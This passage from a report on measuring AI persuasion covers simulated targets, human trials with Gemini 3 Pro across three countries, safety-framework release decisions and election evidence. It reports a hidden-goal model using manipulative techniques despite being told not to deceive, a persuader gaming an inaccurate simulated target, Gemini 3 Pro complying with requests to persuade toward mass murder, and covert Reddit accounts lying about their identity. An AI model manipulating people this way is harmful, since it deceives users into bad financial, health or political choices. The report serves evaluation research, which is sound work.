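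Training a model against a simulated target requires much more of the target than any of these uses. Training rewards whatever moves the target, including tactics that work only because the simulation is wrong. Moore and colleagues warn that an unfaithful target can systematically favour the wrong strategies. For example, a persuader trained on the simplest PersuasionTrace target might learn to repeat itself. Its score would rise throughout training, and only a new test with people would show that it had become worse at persuading them.

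## Judging risk beyond the people tested

A trial with real people avoids the errors of simulation, but it still measures only the people who took part. Suppose a trial finds that an AI gets an extra 10% of participants to move money into a dubious fund. To say how much harm the AI could do, an evaluator also has to estimate how many people would meet it and how many of them would listen:

people changed = people reached × share who engage × effect

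If a fraudster messages a million people and 2% engage, a 10% effect means 2,000 victims. If the same AI is in an app that a million people open for financial advice and 60% engage, the same effect means 60,000 victims. The trial measures only the 10% effect, and even that may not carry over, since people who answer a stranger's message may be more trusting or more bored than paid volunteers.

The calculation assumes that people outside the trial respond as the participants did, in a similar setting and after a similar amount of exposure. It also assumes that somebody wants to use the AI this way and that the model will comply. Most trials instruct the model to persuade, so they measure what it can do when instructed but give little idea of how often people will ask it to.

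### Three subjects in three countries

In the nine Google DeepMind studies, Akbulut and colleagues varied both the people and the setting. They recruited 3,749 people in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India through crowd-work websites. Participants either read one-sided cards or talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and, in some cases, instructions to manipulate them.

In the public policy task, participants rated a national policy, such as high-speed rail in the UK or farm subsidies in India. After the conversation or the cards, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (£3 in the UK) to a campaign group. In the finance task, they split an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake an extra £1 bonus on their plan. In the health task, they chose between two supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects, and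 could trade some of their bonus for a trial pack.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, but participants learned this only at the end, so they thought they were deciding about small amounts of real money.

The percentages below come from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
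|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial pack | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI's advantage over the cards was largest in finance and smallest in health. The differences in donations and trial packs were not statistically significant. The finance bonus is also an ambiguous measure of persuasion. Participants staked it on their final plan, so someone who rejected the AI's advice and confidently backed their own plan would count too.

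Part of the gap between finance and health comes from the cards. Akbulut and colleagues also counted how many people who already leaned towards the AI's position moved at least half of the remaining distance towards it. With the manipulative AI, 49% did so in finance and 59% in health, compared with 17% and 58% with the cards. Measured against the cards, the AI therefore seems to have a large effect in finance and almost none in health. The health cards were written as reviews from other users, which people may find more convincing than analysts' opinions. An evaluator who wants to compare topics needs a neutral control conversation in each, because a one-sided card also persuades people.

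The model given only a hidden goal sometimes used manipulative techniques even though it was instructed not to deceive anyone. The number of these techniques was a poor predictor of influence, but the kind may matter more. Appeals to fear were among the most common techniques, yet people moved less in conversations that contained them and more in conversations that contained attacks on an out-group. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

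The counts are also rough, because the language model that made them was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on deliberately difficult ones.

### What a test in one country misses

Results differed between countries on every outcome in all three subjects. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to sign, pay or ask for advice in the policy and health tasks. Whether they seemed easier or harder to influence would therefore have depended on whether a study measured only actions or only beliefs.

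Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that findings from one place may not generalise to another, but their tests don't show that the AI's effect differs between countries. They pooled participants from different conditions and compared how often people in each country changed their minds or acted. Indian participants, for example, might donate more readily whether they talk to an AI or read a card. The policies and funds also differed by country, so some of the gap between countries may come from the topics. Topics are unlikely to explain all of it, because India still differed from the other two countries on health, where the published materials list a single set of supplements.

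The key test is whether the gap between the AI and the control group differs between countries. Like any comparison of subgroups, this takes a much larger sample. A developer that can't afford one should name the country in its claim. "Moves UK volunteers by 10 points" is a good finding, but it is very weak evidence about the effects of a launch in India.

### How the results enter release decisions

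Google released Gemini 3 Pro after a much smaller test than this. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) had added harmful manipulation to the dangers it checks for before releasing a model. For each danger, it sets a "critical capability level" beyond which a model may need extra safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" enough that it would reasonably be expected to add to severe harm.

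Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK recruited through Prolific. Some talked to a model instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while others read cards. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures but not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not come near the alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level, and judged it acceptable to release.

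The comparison with the older model is weak evidence. The groups that talked to an AI had 421 people in total. Even with that many people per model, the study would have had 80% power only to detect differences of about 10 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no outcome. Several releases in a row could each be 5 points more persuasive than the last, and tests of this size would usually find no significant difference between consecutive models. Comparing every new model with the same fixed control would reveal the cumulative increase.

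The report's section on manipulation also gives no figure for the alert threshold, so an outsider can't check how far below it the model was. The test measured donations, petitions and opinions, so it couldn't measure the AI's advantage over the cards in finance, where the wider studies later found that advantage to be largest.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 14 pages on manipulation, up from about three for Gemini 3 Pro. It includes a long assessment against the critical level and a section on independent external testing. The current version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning harm caused by people who use the model for bad ends.

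OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, tracked persuasion, but in April 2025 the company removed it, leaving it to usage rules and monitoring. The blogger Zvi argued in *AI Companion Piece* (2025) that persuasion belonged in the framework. Usage rules are hard to enforce. Thirty-nine congressional candidates reported paying for an OpenAI subscription despite AI companies' limits on campaign use, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models in its 2024 scaling policy but considered the ability too poorly understood to set a threshold.

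The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further. A template for developers from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, with cyberattacks, loss of control, and biological and other weapons. The code mentions studies with people alongside other methods, such as benchmarks and simulations, so a developer can follow it without recruiting anybody. None of these policies, in the versions described here, requires human participants in a test of persuasion.

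One reason not to require human tests for every claim is that nobody can ethically test whether a model talks people into terrorism. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, therefore measures whether a model will try. In a follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests, including ones about mass murder, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on clearly harmful topics. These results inform part of the assumption about motive, because a model that refuses is less useful to a recruiter for a violent group, however persuasive it might have been.

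### Why the effect is hard to see outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI was helping campaigns win in the US midterm elections and found none, even though Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can out-persuade champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans, who did about 90% of that spending, lost badly, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If the adverts had produced a late swing that the polls didn't capture, the polls should have underestimated Republicans instead.

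This evidence is weaker than it sounds. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) shows how much was spent on these adverts by early October, but the strong experimental results come from conversations, and a viewer can't argue with a video. Many other things also affect elections, and nobody randomly assigned the adverts.

According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it texted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting a million voters would produce 17,000 replies and at most 3,400 conversations of that length. Experiments don't measure this drop-off, because they pay participants for their attention.

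Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also argues that getting people's attention is the difficult part. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. The AI's words cost almost nothing to produce, but getting voters to read them still costs money, which limits the saving to between a quarter and a half.

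In the eight-week field experiment mentioned earlier, repeated exposure to hidden AI persuasion had little effect on participants' political views. This counts against assuming that small effects add up from one conversation to the next.

But a real effect could easily go unnoticed. If the campaign's chatbot won over 5% of everyone who replied, an impressive result, it would gain 850 votes per million people texted. That is less than a tenth of a percentage point, which no poll with a four-point error could detect. Covert campaigns are even harder to judge. Tadepalli notes that none of the five foreign operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached much of an audience, but the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, finds that AI can improve such campaigns but that their influence on public opinion remains an open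 question.

Experiments may also understate what a model could do, because researchers have to follow rules that a manipulator would ignore. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, compares two results for GPT-4o. Paid raters placed its arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Covert University of Zurich accounts on Reddit, which lied about who they were, reached about the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. The gap between these figures doesn't measure how much lying helps, because the first is based on raters' judgements of texts and the second on whether readers changed their minds.

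Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI's broad persuasive ability lies between that of a typical person and a typical professional. This estimate seems too low for text conversations that people have already agreed to have, where the evidence of AI's persuasiveness is strong. It may be about right if persuasion includes getting people to listen in the first place.

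The sceptics have the better case about the last election. But a release decision depends on what could happen next, and the lack of visible effects so far is weaker evidence about that. The difficulty of getting people's attention protects them from strangers using chatbots to persuade them, but much less from an assistant they already ask for advice, if whoever controls its instructions gives it a hidden goal.

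### What to report

Readers can judge whether a result applies to them only if they know who took part and what participants thought the study involved. Reports can easily omit what participants believed about their partner. Tomaino and other researchers disagree about how these beliefs affect persuasion, so a report should state both what the researchers told participants and what participants believed.

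The invented entries below are for the earlier example of a model that tries to talk volunteers out of £20.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Who the counterparts were | 1,000 UK adults from Prolific, deciding about £20 they had earned in an earlier task |
| What they knew | 70% had never bought an investment; none had heard of the fund, which was invented |
| What they believed about their partner | All were told it could be a person or an AI; afterwards, 64% thought it was an AI |
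| What the AI was told | To get the participant to invest, by any argument, including false ones |
| Exposure | One 15-minute text chat, which participants were paid to finish |
| Who was excluded | 40 people who failed an attention check before the chat |
| Who dropped out | 31 from the AI group and 12 from the control group, counted as investing nothing |
| Which groups were absent | People outside the UK, people who rarely go online, and anyone in serious debt, whom the researchers screened out for their protection |
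| What the sample supports | In one paid session, the model got UK volunteers to invest £4 more of their £20 than a control conversation did |
| What it doesn't support | Any figure for life savings, for people in debt or for people who would have ignored the first message |
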